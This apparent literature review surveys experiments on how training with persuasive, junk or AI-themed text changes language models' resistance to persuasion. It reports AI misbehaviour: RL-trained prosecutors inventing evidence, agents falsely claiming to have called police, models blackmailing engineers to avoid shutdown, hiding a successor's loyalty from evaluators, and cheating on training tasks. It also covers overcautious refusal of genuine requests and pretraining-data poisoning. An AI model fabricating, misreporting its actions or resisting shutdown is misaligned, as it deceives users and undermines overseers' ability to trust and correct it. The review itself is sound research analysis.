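Sadab and colleagues found no tendency for the best persuaders to be the weakest holders, a pattern that might appear if learning to persuade reduced resistance. Across their fifteen models, the correlation between winning as a requester and winning as a holder was 0.14. Sakhawat and Sadab had earlier found a correlation of 0.33 between ratings for the two skills, using eight models. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

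These results do little to settle the question. With only fifteen models, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.6. More capable models may also be better at both tasks, which could hide a trade-off within any one model. The results do show that a developer can't infer a model's resistance to persuasion from its skill at persuading. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was among the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder.

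In the earlier tournament, Sakhawat and Sadab found that holders who asked for verification tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38), whereas those who explicitly refused tended to do slightly worse (−0.14). This is probably compatible with the later finding that refusing on the first turn predicts smaller losses, because Sadab and colleagues appear to count any first turn without a gift as a refusal, including one that only asks for proof.

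A good answer can still persuade a holder that asks where the money will go, but not one that has learned only to refuse. Both may finish the game with $100, so that result alone doesn't show whether a holder is using judgement.

### Training on arguments about harmless subjects

The next two experiments use a dataset that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released in 2024. It contains short arguments for 56 claims on subjects such as content moderation and the regulation of emotional AI companions. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims under four prompts. Under one prompt they had to make a compelling case to sceptics, under another to mix emotional, logical and credibility-based appeals, and under a third to use logical reasoning. The fourth allowed them to invent facts and sources. Readers rated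 their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The prompt that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments overall, and logic and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used these arguments in *Emergent Persuasion* to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model from Alibaba. In each training example, the claim was the user's message and the argument was the reply to imitate. They left out all 280 arguments written under the deceptive prompt to test whether honest persuasion on harmless subjects could have harmful effects.

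Models wrote roughly five in six of the remaining arguments in the training set. Chang and colleagues don't give this proportion, but it can be calculated from Anthropic's design. Five models, four prompts and 56 claims make 1,120 model-written arguments, and removing the 280 deceptive ones leaves 840. Three human writers per claim add 168. The experiment therefore tests the hypothesis more closely than its description suggests, although only one of the three remaining prompts asked for emotional appeals.

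The test used 600 claims of varying harmfulness. A simulated user began by disagreeing with a claim, and a judge model classified whether the reply tried to persuade the user of it. The prompt did not tell the model to persuade. After fine-tuning, the rate of persuasion attempts rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy claims, from 59% to 72% on harmless opinions, from 25% to 33% on claims that favoured weakening control over AI, and from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful claims. The rate barely changed on controversial subjects, going from 78% to 77%.

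The replies in the training data always argue for the claim in the user's message, so these increases may mean only that the model learned to take a side and defend it, not that it believed more conspiracy theories. The published examples suggest something like this. Where the original model offered a balanced comment, the fine-tuned version often took a firm position for or against the claim. Because the test doesn't count arguments against a claim, it probably understates how opinionated the model became.

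Chang and colleagues also found that adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, including in a direction derived from examples of persuasion, did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade. Fine-tuning on deliberately evil replies increased attempts to persuade people of harmful claims, raising the rate for conspiracies to 70%, but it reduced the rate for harmless facts from 91% to 6%. Benign persuasion training raised the rate for both conspiracies and harmless facts, so it seems to have made the model more argumentative in general rather than specifically drawn to falsehoods.

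The size of the effect is uncertain because Chang and colleagues trained one model on one persuasion dataset with one random seed, and reported no margins of error. They also had no control group, such as a model trained on balanced discussions of the same 56 claims, to show whether the persuasive style mattered or whether any fine-tuning on opinionated subjects would have the same effect.

The test doesn't measure resistance to persuasion, because nobody tries to change the model's mind with a series of arguments. If anything, the fine-tuned model contradicted people more readily. In one example, a user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong. The original model agreed, but the fine-tuned version disagreed and suggested that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary. That is terrible judgement, but the model wasn't giving in to the user. A model trained this way could well become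 harder to persuade, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

### Effects on human readers

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people changed their minds, whereas *Emergent Persuasion* measured how often the model tried to persuade. The researchers started from an existing version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to refuse less. It still refused requests to make text more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which removed the remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on Anthropic's arguments and gave it preference training on pairs of arguments in which readers had found one more convincing.

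A total of 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions and reported their position before and after each one. Each person saw texts from only one source.

| Source of the texts, from Dalmiere and colleagues | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral statements | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy training, then persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| Conspiracy training, persuasive fine-tuning, then preference training | 0.185 |
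| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training alone, which is usually considered a small to moderate effect. Preference training added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from the dataset during fine-tuning, since the preference pairs came from the same arguments.

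The persuasion-trained model had received more training than the conspiracy-only model, and the comparison lacked a control with the same amount of extra training on neutral text. GPT-4's personalised arguments also moved readers no more than a one-sentence neutral statement, which is odd given that Anthropic had found Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as human writers. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that fine-tuning on these arguments teaches a model something about persuading people, beyond a combative manner.

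The experiment provides no evidence about the model's own resistance to persuasion, because the model tried to persuade only people. The researchers had also deliberately removed the model's refusals before the persuasive fine-tuning, so few were left to lose. This would have hidden any further drop in refusals, which is a likely effect of such fine-tuning.

Together, the two studies suggest that training on Anthropic's arguments makes models more inclined to persuade and better at it. Neither group tested whether its trained model would give up correct answers when argued with. This experiment would need few resources, because the dataset is public and the models are small. The two-way test that Tan and colleagues devised would suit it well.

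### A loss of judgement under reinforcement learning

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closest to measuring judgement directly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns from those scores rather than by copying persuasive text.

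The experiment used criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. The trained model acted as prosecutor and another model as juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and earned a higher score the more it raised the juror's stated probability of a conviction. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could identify claims that the prosecutor had made up. Against a sceptical juror, two small Qwen models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps.

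Wei and colleagues tested whether the models recognised these inventions as false. They collected 100 invented claims from each of three points in training, then asked versions of the model from all three points whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Given the same set of claims, versions with more persuasion training accepted more of them as true. This happened even when the model was asked outside the courtroom conversation and saw only the case background and the evidence. The error rate was higher still when the model had to answer in the middle of its own speech for the prosecution.

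This looks like a loss of judgement, but every claim in the test was false, so the models may just have become more likely to answer "true" to everything. Repeating the test with real evidence mixed in would show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to training on persuasive text. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for shifting the juror's belief by any means, and the shifts tended to be larger when the models invented evidence. A model trained to imitate honest arguments is not rewarded for shifting beliefs. In some runs, Wei and colleagues did train the models to imitate 614 model-written speeches that an automated check had found free of dishonest or coercive tactics. Before any reinforcement learning, the combination of this training and a prompt defining the tactics made the models use them less. The reduction was 45% in the smaller model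 when GPT-5.4-mini had written the speeches. The researchers don't report whether imitation alone changed how well the model recognised false claims.

Training could restore this ability. In one set of runs, the models practised judging claims while learning to persuade. The examples included real evidence, paraphrases of real evidence, evidence with one detail altered, and the models' own fabrications. This mix made it harder to judge the examples correctly by length or style alone. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but they used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before. Penalising the tactics made the models use far fewer of them but did not make them significantly better at identifying fabrications.

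## Experiments that train a model to answer persuasion

Most experiments so far have trained the model to make persuasive appeals. Others put the appeal in the message the model receives and train it to reply by judging the appeal. Models wrote much of this persuasive text, so these experiments also test whether just seeing such text in training does harm. So far, this exposure doesn't seem to be harmful.

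### Balancing resistance and acceptance

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced persuasion-balanced training. Tan and colleagues' later preference training resembles it. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, argued over trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second tended to adopt the first one's answer. The models then took turns as persuader and persuadee. The persuader wrote one reply that used logic, one that appealed to emotion and one that claimed expertise. The persuadee wrote one reply after being told never to change its answer, and another after being told to treat the other model as an expert who is always right. Each reply started a new branch, so each question produced a tree of conversations up to four turns long.

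A turn earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points of the turns that followed from it:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), summed over the replies y′ to turn y

When the persuadee starts with the right answer, its turn scores 3 if it stands firm and two later turns also give the right answer. Its turn scores 0 if it gives in and no later turn mentions the right answer. Training on this pair of turns teaches a model to stand firm. When the persuadee starts out wrong, the same rule usually favours giving in. A turn that only says "I disagree" can also score well if it leads to correct answers later.

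The researchers kept only pairs in which the two replies gave different answers, which left 3,554 for training. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies and then applied DPO to the pairs. One version of each model learned only from pairs that favoured resisting persuasion, one only from pairs that favoured accepting it, and one from equal numbers of both. In half of the test examples, another model tried to talk the trained model out of a correct answer, and in the other half it offered a correction to a wrong answer.

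| Model and training, from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Kept a correct answer | Adopted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
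| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made the smaller Llama keep twice as many correct answers, but it accepted less than a fifth of the corrections. If these results are treated as acceptance rates for sound and unsound appeals, resist-only training moved the criterion from −0.42 (leaning towards acceptance) to +0.49 (leaning towards rejection). It also lowered d′, which measures how well the model tells sound appeals from unsound ones, by about 0.4. Balanced training moved the criterion close to zero and raised d′ by about 0.9. These figures are rough because a third answer, or no answer, counted as a failure in either half of the test, and some resist-only versions of the larger model did stop answering questions.

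In a separate test, a persuader argued for false answers over several rounds. Before training, the 70B model adopted the false answer 61% of the time. This rose to 86% after accept-only training, and fell to 15% after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training. All three training sets contained model-written persuasive text, so the same kind of text can strengthen or weaken resistance, depending on which reply the training favours.

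The accept-only version learned from conversations in which accepting the other side's point led to more correct answers, but it still became more willing to accept false claims. This suggests that training only on honest arguments can make a model easier to mislead. Training data in which the user is always right could plausibly have the same effect, even if it contains no deception.

The persuader in that test used logical arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller Llama with emotional appeals and with claims of expertise.

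| Share of false answers adopted by Llama-3.1-8B | Logical | Emotional | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| Accept-only | 57.5% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
| Resist-only | 29.9% | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| Balanced | 38.4% | 32.3% | 31.9% |

Balanced training reduced the average success rate of all three kinds of appeal by about a third. The training dialogues included all three, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind. However, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, emotional appeals succeeded 38% of the time after balanced training, up from 29%. That result varied a lot between training runs and may be noise.

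Balanced training also made the 70B model a better partner in discussions with the weaker 8B model. Before this training, when the 70B model answered first, the 8B model often talked it out of correct answers. Afterward, the 70B model usually improved the 8B model's answers, whichever model answered first.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then found that they could predict about 96% of the 8B model's decisions to keep or change its answer from the probabilities it assigned to that answer and to the rival one. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to compare claims with its stored knowledge. That works for trivia, but it offers little protection against claims that the model cannot check this way, such as a notice that a particular university has closed.

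### False notices and genuine ones

Kanaan and colleagues trained models on notices of that sort. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the 249 false ones. In one, a university announces a two-week closure and threatens to cancel the reader's financial aid unless a form arrives by 5 p.m. The user asks the model to submit the form. The model learns to take no action and to give the same reply it gives to all 249 notices, a sentence saying that the message looks false or like a scam and advising the user to check through an official channel. In the genuine counterpart, the university announces that registration is open for a volunteer fair, and the model learns to submit the form as asked.

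The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on this mix, three times each. They also trained control versions of both models on genuine notices alone, for the same length of time. The test used 203 genuine requests and 204 real attacks, about half of them false claims from fact-checking archives and half fraudulent text messages. In one form of the test, the model first rated the message's credibility.

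| From Kanaan and colleagues | Untrained | Control: genuine notices only | Trained on false and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action on real attacks** | | | |
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |
| **Correct action on genuine requests** | | | |
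| Llama, rating first | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

When the rating came first, the training cut harmful actions by 50 percentage points in Llama and 71 in Gemma. Llama still carried out nearly all genuine requests, but Gemma refused about one in six. General caution cannot explain the whole improvement, because d′, which measures how well the models' actions distinguished harmful requests from genuine ones, rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 in Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 in Gemma.

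The protection was weaker without the rating, and Llama's result varied so much between the three training runs that the true effect could be zero. The figures without the rating are probably more realistic, since an assistant doesn't normally rate each message before acting on it. Gemma carried out 99% of genuine requests without the rating, so the rating question seems mainly to have made it more cautious about everything.

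It is unclear what the models learned to look for. The false university notice sets a deadline and threatens a loss, while the genuine one does neither. If most pairs differ in this way, a model could do well in training by refusing anything urgent, and the same rule would work on many real scams. Testing it on genuine urgent messages, such as a final reminder of a real bill, would show whether it had learned more than this rule. The training and the test used the same four tools, and the researchers did not check whether the models lost other abilities.

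### Compliance without persuasion in the data

The control versions are the most relevant to whether persuasive data weakens a model. Their training contained no deception, threats or emotional pressure, yet they carried out 97.2% and 98.7% of the attacks in the rating-first test. Better tool use cannot explain much of the increase, because the untrained models already handled 97.5% of genuine requests correctly. Every request in the control data ended in an action, and the models seem to have learned to act every time.

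It is hard to say whether the control versions also got worse at telling sound requests from unsound ones. They carried out almost all requests of both kinds, and with rates so close to 100%, handling just a few requests differently would change d′ considerably.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, when they trained several models on harmless web-browsing or coding tasks. After the web training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 61.9% of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9%, down from 31.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 19.9% of harmful coding tasks before training and 3.2% afterwards.

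Some of the increase in completed harmful tasks probably reflects greater skill, because Llama also became much better at harmless web tasks. Qwen2.5-7B completed four times as many harmful web tasks after training, even though it refused more of them than before. Skill is a less likely explanation for the results of *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), which measured whether a model would leak information in a simulated scenario. Llama-3.3-70B leaked information in 4.6% of runs before training on harmless examples of tool use and 15.5% after, though leaking is a different failure from giving in to an appeal.

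Hahm and colleagues also provide evidence that the training weakened the models' habit of opening with a refusal more than their ability to judge which tasks are harmful. Before the training, every refusal by Llama in the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was far more likely to start the task immediately. When the researchers made every reply begin with "I can't", the trained model refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell by more than half.

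They then searched automatically for better openings. The best ones raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68% and lowered success on harmless ones by only 1.8%. The same opening preceded every reply, so the trained models must still have distinguished most harmful tasks from harmless ones.

An experiment that trains on persuasive text without refusals therefore needs more than an untrained model for comparison. The missing refusals alone could explain much of the change in the persuasion-trained holder in Sadab and colleagues' bargaining game. The size of that change doesn't rule out this explanation, because harmless data pushed compliance almost to its limit in the control versions.

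A better experiment would use four training sets, matched in format and length: persuasive text with and without refusals, and neutral text with and without refusals. If only the models trained without refusals became easier to persuade, the missing refusals would be the cause. If persuasive text made models easier to persuade than neutral text did, whether or not the set included refusals, that would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

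### Distrust that does not stop action

A model can also judge an appeal correctly and still act on it, as Kanaan and colleagues' five untrained models often did. Their further tests suggest that obedience to the user explains much of this. In the original test, the user asked outright for the harmful action. When the user instead forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. The rate of harmful action on notices that the models distrusted fell from 67% to 27%. Correct actions on genuine notices declined by a similar proportion, so the models acted less often in general.

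Adding spelling mistakes, generic greetings and other signs of a scam to the notices had much less effect. Credibility ratings dropped by about one point on the seven-point scale, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

The kind of risk also mattered. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false notice that asked for a payment or credentials, but acted on 48% of those that gave false schedules, locations or procedures, even though it rated them 1.7 out of 7 on average. This is understandable, because the model could not check these notices, the user had asked it to act, and a wrong calendar entry looks less dangerous than a bank transfer.

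Harmful actions were also 15 percentage points more common, on average, when the models weren't asked for a rating first. A test that asks for one will therefore tend to make a model look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

Kanaan and colleagues also tried a short warning that urgent deadlines, account checks and fees are common in fraud. It reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of the five models. Adding model-written examples of misleading messages, as inoculation theory suggests, did no better than the warning alone.

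Much of the warning's benefit came from the models acting less often. Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its correct actions on genuine requests also fell, from 89% to 48%. These figures imply that the d′ of its actions, which measures how well they distinguished genuine requests from false ones, fell slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.4. Llama's fell from 1.1 to 0.7. After the warning, all five models' credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine ones better, as measured by AUC, but their actions didn't become more selective.

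In the rating-only test, example messages made one small model more distrustful but no more discerning. The result was similar for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Warnings and examples moved its criterion by 0.34 to 0.38 towards distrust, while its AUC rose by less than 0.035. A plain instruction to be sceptical raised its AUC by 0.094, but also made the model far more distrustful of everything.

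Two people checked 150 of the supposedly misleading texts in this test and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The AUC therefore measures how well the models separated generated stories from official guidance, not how well they detected deception. The false notices are better evidence about the models' judgement of deception. In that test, training on both kinds of notice made actions more selective and the warning did not, although the two results come from different sets of messages.

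### Training agents to check

Refusing a suspicious request is safe only if the request is false. An agent with tools can often check by calling the supposed sender or looking up an account. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, trained a model to make such checks during long conversations with another model playing a fraudster. The fraudster might pose as a relative, ask for a small sum for parking, and work up to a large deposit for surgery. When the agent refused, the fraudster switched from urgency to emotional pressure.

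The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. On each turn, the model earned points for checking a claim or resisting pressure and lost points for risky actions such as transferring money. At the end of the conversation, it earned a further point if the attack failed and lost half a point if the attack succeeded. Another model kept writing new scams for training, based on its record of what had worked.

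In the Chinese-language test, training cut the share of successful attacks from 84.3% to 38.8%. A supervised version, trained to imitate only the replies that had earned points, lowered it to 56.3%, and searching for a better safety prompt without any training lowered it to 73.8%. All 320 tasks in the benchmark are attacks, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. But the trained model also checked 24.7% of the checkable claims, up from 9.9%, which is some evidence that it learned more than refusal.

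The agents' reports of their own actions were unreliable. Some agents said they had called the police when they had not used any tool. A safety prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on the model GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the number of such false reports rose from 187 to 221, so reading only the replies would have overstated the prompt's benefit. In Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning reduced false reports from 120 to 37.

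### The immunisation proposal

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose making exposure to falsehoods a routine part of fine-tuning. They would devote 5–10% of the training tokens to false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. They argue that misleading text follows recurring patterns, including vague attributions, invented citations and emotional exaggeration, so a model that learns to reject these patterns should also resist new false claims. Developers would have to collect falsehoods across many subjects and languages, and store them separately from other data so that nobody mistakes them for facts.

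Raza and colleagues trained four small models on a mix of 1,611 false claims from fact-checking collections and 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs. The models' average rejection rate on 200 false claims they had not seen rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12.4 percentage points, and the average score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by half a point.

Mistral-7B's rejection rate rose with the share of false claims in its training data, from 47.5% with none to 64.5% at 2%, 79.0% at 5% and 85.0% at 20%. At 20%, however, its MMLU score dropped by 3.2 points. Training on health claims alone gave a rejection rate of 84% for new health claims, 62% for political ones and 69% for scientific ones. The results don't include the rates before training for each subject, so it isn't clear how much of the resistance carried over from health to the other subjects.

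These results don't show that the models learned to tell true claims from false ones. The standalone claims in the training set were all false, and the truthful examples were all question-answer pairs, so a model could fit the data by rejecting every standalone claim. That model would also do well on the rejection test, which contained only false claims. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunised models might refuse legitimate requests. The experiment also had no version trained on the truthful pairs alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the false claims. The lack of true standalone claims is the more serious problem, and adding some in the same style to both the training data and the test would address it.

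The word "immunise" can also refer to inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask a model to misbehave during training to prevent bad behaviour later. This method does not use labelled falsehoods. The psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko recommend it, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a way to train resistance without a stock refusal. The researchers asked the model a question and saved its reply. They then added a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer, and trained the model to give the saved reply. The method suits sycophancy, because a user's preference isn't evidence about arithmetic. It wouldn't teach a model to weigh a real argument, because the user in these examples never gives one.

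Such training may depend on the model already being able to recognise the falsehood. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write medical text based on false distinctions between equivalent drugs. The models had the knowledge to recognise the error, but some complied every time. With better prompts and fine-tuning on illogical requests, the models rejected nearly all such requests.

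*BrokenMath* (2025) tried a similar approach with false mathematical statements, whose errors can be hard to find. In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the examples dealt with false statements and the rest were valid problems. Fine-tuning reduced the rate at which Qwen3-4B went along with false statements only from 55.5% to 50.9%. The model noticed false premises more often, but it still frequently failed to work out what the problem should have been.

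## Experiments on text that models read as documents

Models read most web text during pretraining, where no paired reply shows them how to respond to an appeal. In some experiments on this kind of exposure, models that read more bad text became less capable or behaved worse, while in others they became better at recognising bad text and easier to correct. None of the researchers tested whether arguing with the trained models would make them give up a correct answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

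### Junk posts and "brain rot"

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on trivial social media posts makes models worse at reasoning. It used two methods to pick out junk from a million public posts on Twitter (now X).

The first method selected posts by length and engagement, regardless of content. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second method selected posts by style. GPT-4o-mini labelled a post as junk if it covered superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories or exaggerated claims, or if it used clickbait and capitalised words such as "WOW" to get attention. Three graduate students' judgements matched 76% of the labels. Posts selected by style are much closer to persuasive text than posts selected by engagement.

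The researchers took four small assistant models, continued their pretraining on junk or control posts, and then briefly fine-tuned them on 5,000 ordinary requests and replies. The engagement sets held only about 1.2 million tokens each. The results below are for Llama-3-8B. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and worse in the two risk rows.

| Llama-3-8B, from Xing and colleagues | Engagement: all junk | Engagement: all control | Style: all junk | Style: all control | No posts |
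|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 57.2 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Using information in long texts | 71.0 | 89.7 | 86.2 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Risk on harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 88.8 | 68.0 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 61.4 |
| Risk on harmful instructions (HH-RLHF) | 70.8 | 63.4 | 70.2 | 61.8 | 57.2 |
| Agreeableness | 64.3 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 70.6 | 75.6 |

The science score fell as the share of engagement junk rose, from 72.1 with none to 71.2 at 20%, 69.3 at 50%, 64.1 at 80% and 57.2 at 100%. But with 80% style junk, the science score was 77.6, slightly higher than with no junk, and the long-text score had barely changed. These attention-seeking posts hurt the two abilities only when the model was trained on nothing else, and no real pretraining mix is like that.

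In 84% of the wrong science answers after training on engagement junk, the model didn't reason before answering. This could make a model easier to persuade, since a model that skips steps is less likely to notice a gap in someone's argument. But this is a guess, because the science questions didn't include any arguments for the model to resist.

Later training repaired some of the damage. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the worst-affected Llama model on up to 50,000 ordinary examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Fine-tuning helped more than further pretraining on clean web text. The best repaired models still scored below the original by 17.3 points on the science questions, 9 points on long texts and 17.4 points on AdvBench. But those gaps overstate the lasting harm from junk, because the original model had not been trained on any posts. Training on the long, unpopular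 control posts also lowered its score on the science questions by 5 points.

The closest measures of resistance to persuasion are the two tests of harmful instructions, which provide little evidence that attention-seeking posts ("style junk") weaken it. On AdvBench, the risk score was 84.4 after training on style junk and 83.8 after training on the better-written control posts, so almost all of the increase came from continued training on posts, whatever their style. On HH-RLHF, however, style junk raised the risk score by about 8 points over its control.

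For engagement junk, the short length of the posts seems to have mattered more than their popularity. Junk selected by length alone raised the AdvBench risk by 28.6 points over the control, compared with 6.4 points for junk selected by popularity alone. But tests made up only of harmful requests can't separate lost judgement from response bias.

The agreeableness results are also inconclusive. Scores fell with engagement junk and rose with style junk, and the test uses multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, so a higher score need not mean that the model gives in to bad arguments. The posts also date from 2021 to 2023, when people still wrote most of what appeared on Twitter. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small amount of human-written text can damage a small model, but it provides little evidence about model-written persuasion.

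### Stories about misbehaving AI

A model might also learn how to behave from descriptions of systems like itself. TurnTrout (2025) argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict articles about AI systems with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. Anthropic's *persona selection model* suggests a mechanism. To predict novels, interviews and forum threads accurately, a model has to learn to simulate the people and fictional robots in them, and it could then draw on those characters when it acts as an assistant.

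*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic now attributes its own model's behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

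The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* rejects the concern that writing about misaligned AI can make models misaligned, which readers had raised about the group's own scenario. TurnTrout's post on the subject gave an example in which a tracing method linked a model's stated wish to keep running to a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter objected that the second most influential text was about a man facing a snake, so the model could have learned about self-preservation without any stories about AI. Another commenter expected a capable system to work out deception for itself. TurnTrout replied that a model may know about deception without being inclined to deceive, and that the worry is about the inclination.

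The best way to test the argument is to change the documents and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds. The other two were trained on ordinary web text with about 1% model-written documents added, including news stories, research papers and film plots. In these documents an AI system faced a high-stakes choice, and it behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

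In each of the test's 4,174 questions, the model chose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as making its successor loyal to it and hiding this from evaluators. Only some of the questions had matching documents in the training data.

| Share of bad actions chosen before fine-tuning, from Tice and colleagues | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
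| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than documents about badly behaved AI. Adding the bad examples raised the rate by 6 points on matching questions and not at all on the others, perhaps because the web already contains so many such stories. The good examples worked on both sets of questions, and did so better than removing text about AI. They often showed the system considering the bad action and deciding against it.

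This is the clearest evidence so far that a small share of model-written documents in pretraining can change how a model acts. It suggests that how easily a model is persuaded depends on how the people in those documents respond to appeals.

How long such effects last is disputed. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI afterwards chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But the harmful effect survived when the researchers added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining. They trained each version once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

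OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same documents on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three to solve mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller.

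The ranking mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the two copies that had read about AI behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about bad behaviour may have made the issue more salient, so the model later learned good behaviour more easily.

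Effects can also grow after pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested documents meant to give the model a desired character from the start of training. At the end of pretraining, the model trained on them scored only 2.8 points lower on misalignment than an ordinary model. After fine-tuning designed to tie the assistant to that character, the gap was 18.2 points. A persuasion test run only at the end of pretraining could therefore miss a large effect, or detect one that later training would erase.

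Documents can also affect how a learned behaviour generalises. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Training on pretraining-style documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad character stopped the wider misbehaviour. If the same holds for persuasion, the effect of learning to give in to one appeal might depend partly on how the model's training documents portray people who give in.

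### Documents that take a side

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies a subject closer to persuasion. The researchers pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens came from text favouring one of two competing entities. After fine-tuning the models, they compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence favouring the promoted entity with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. Xing and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which manipulating 0.1% of pretraining data was enough to implant beliefs that survived later training.

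This kind of experiment measures whether a model acquires a preference from the documents it is given. That is a form of persuasion, but it happens during training. As with the charity dialogues in Sadab and colleagues' data, a new preference doesn't necessarily make the model easier to persuade of anything else.

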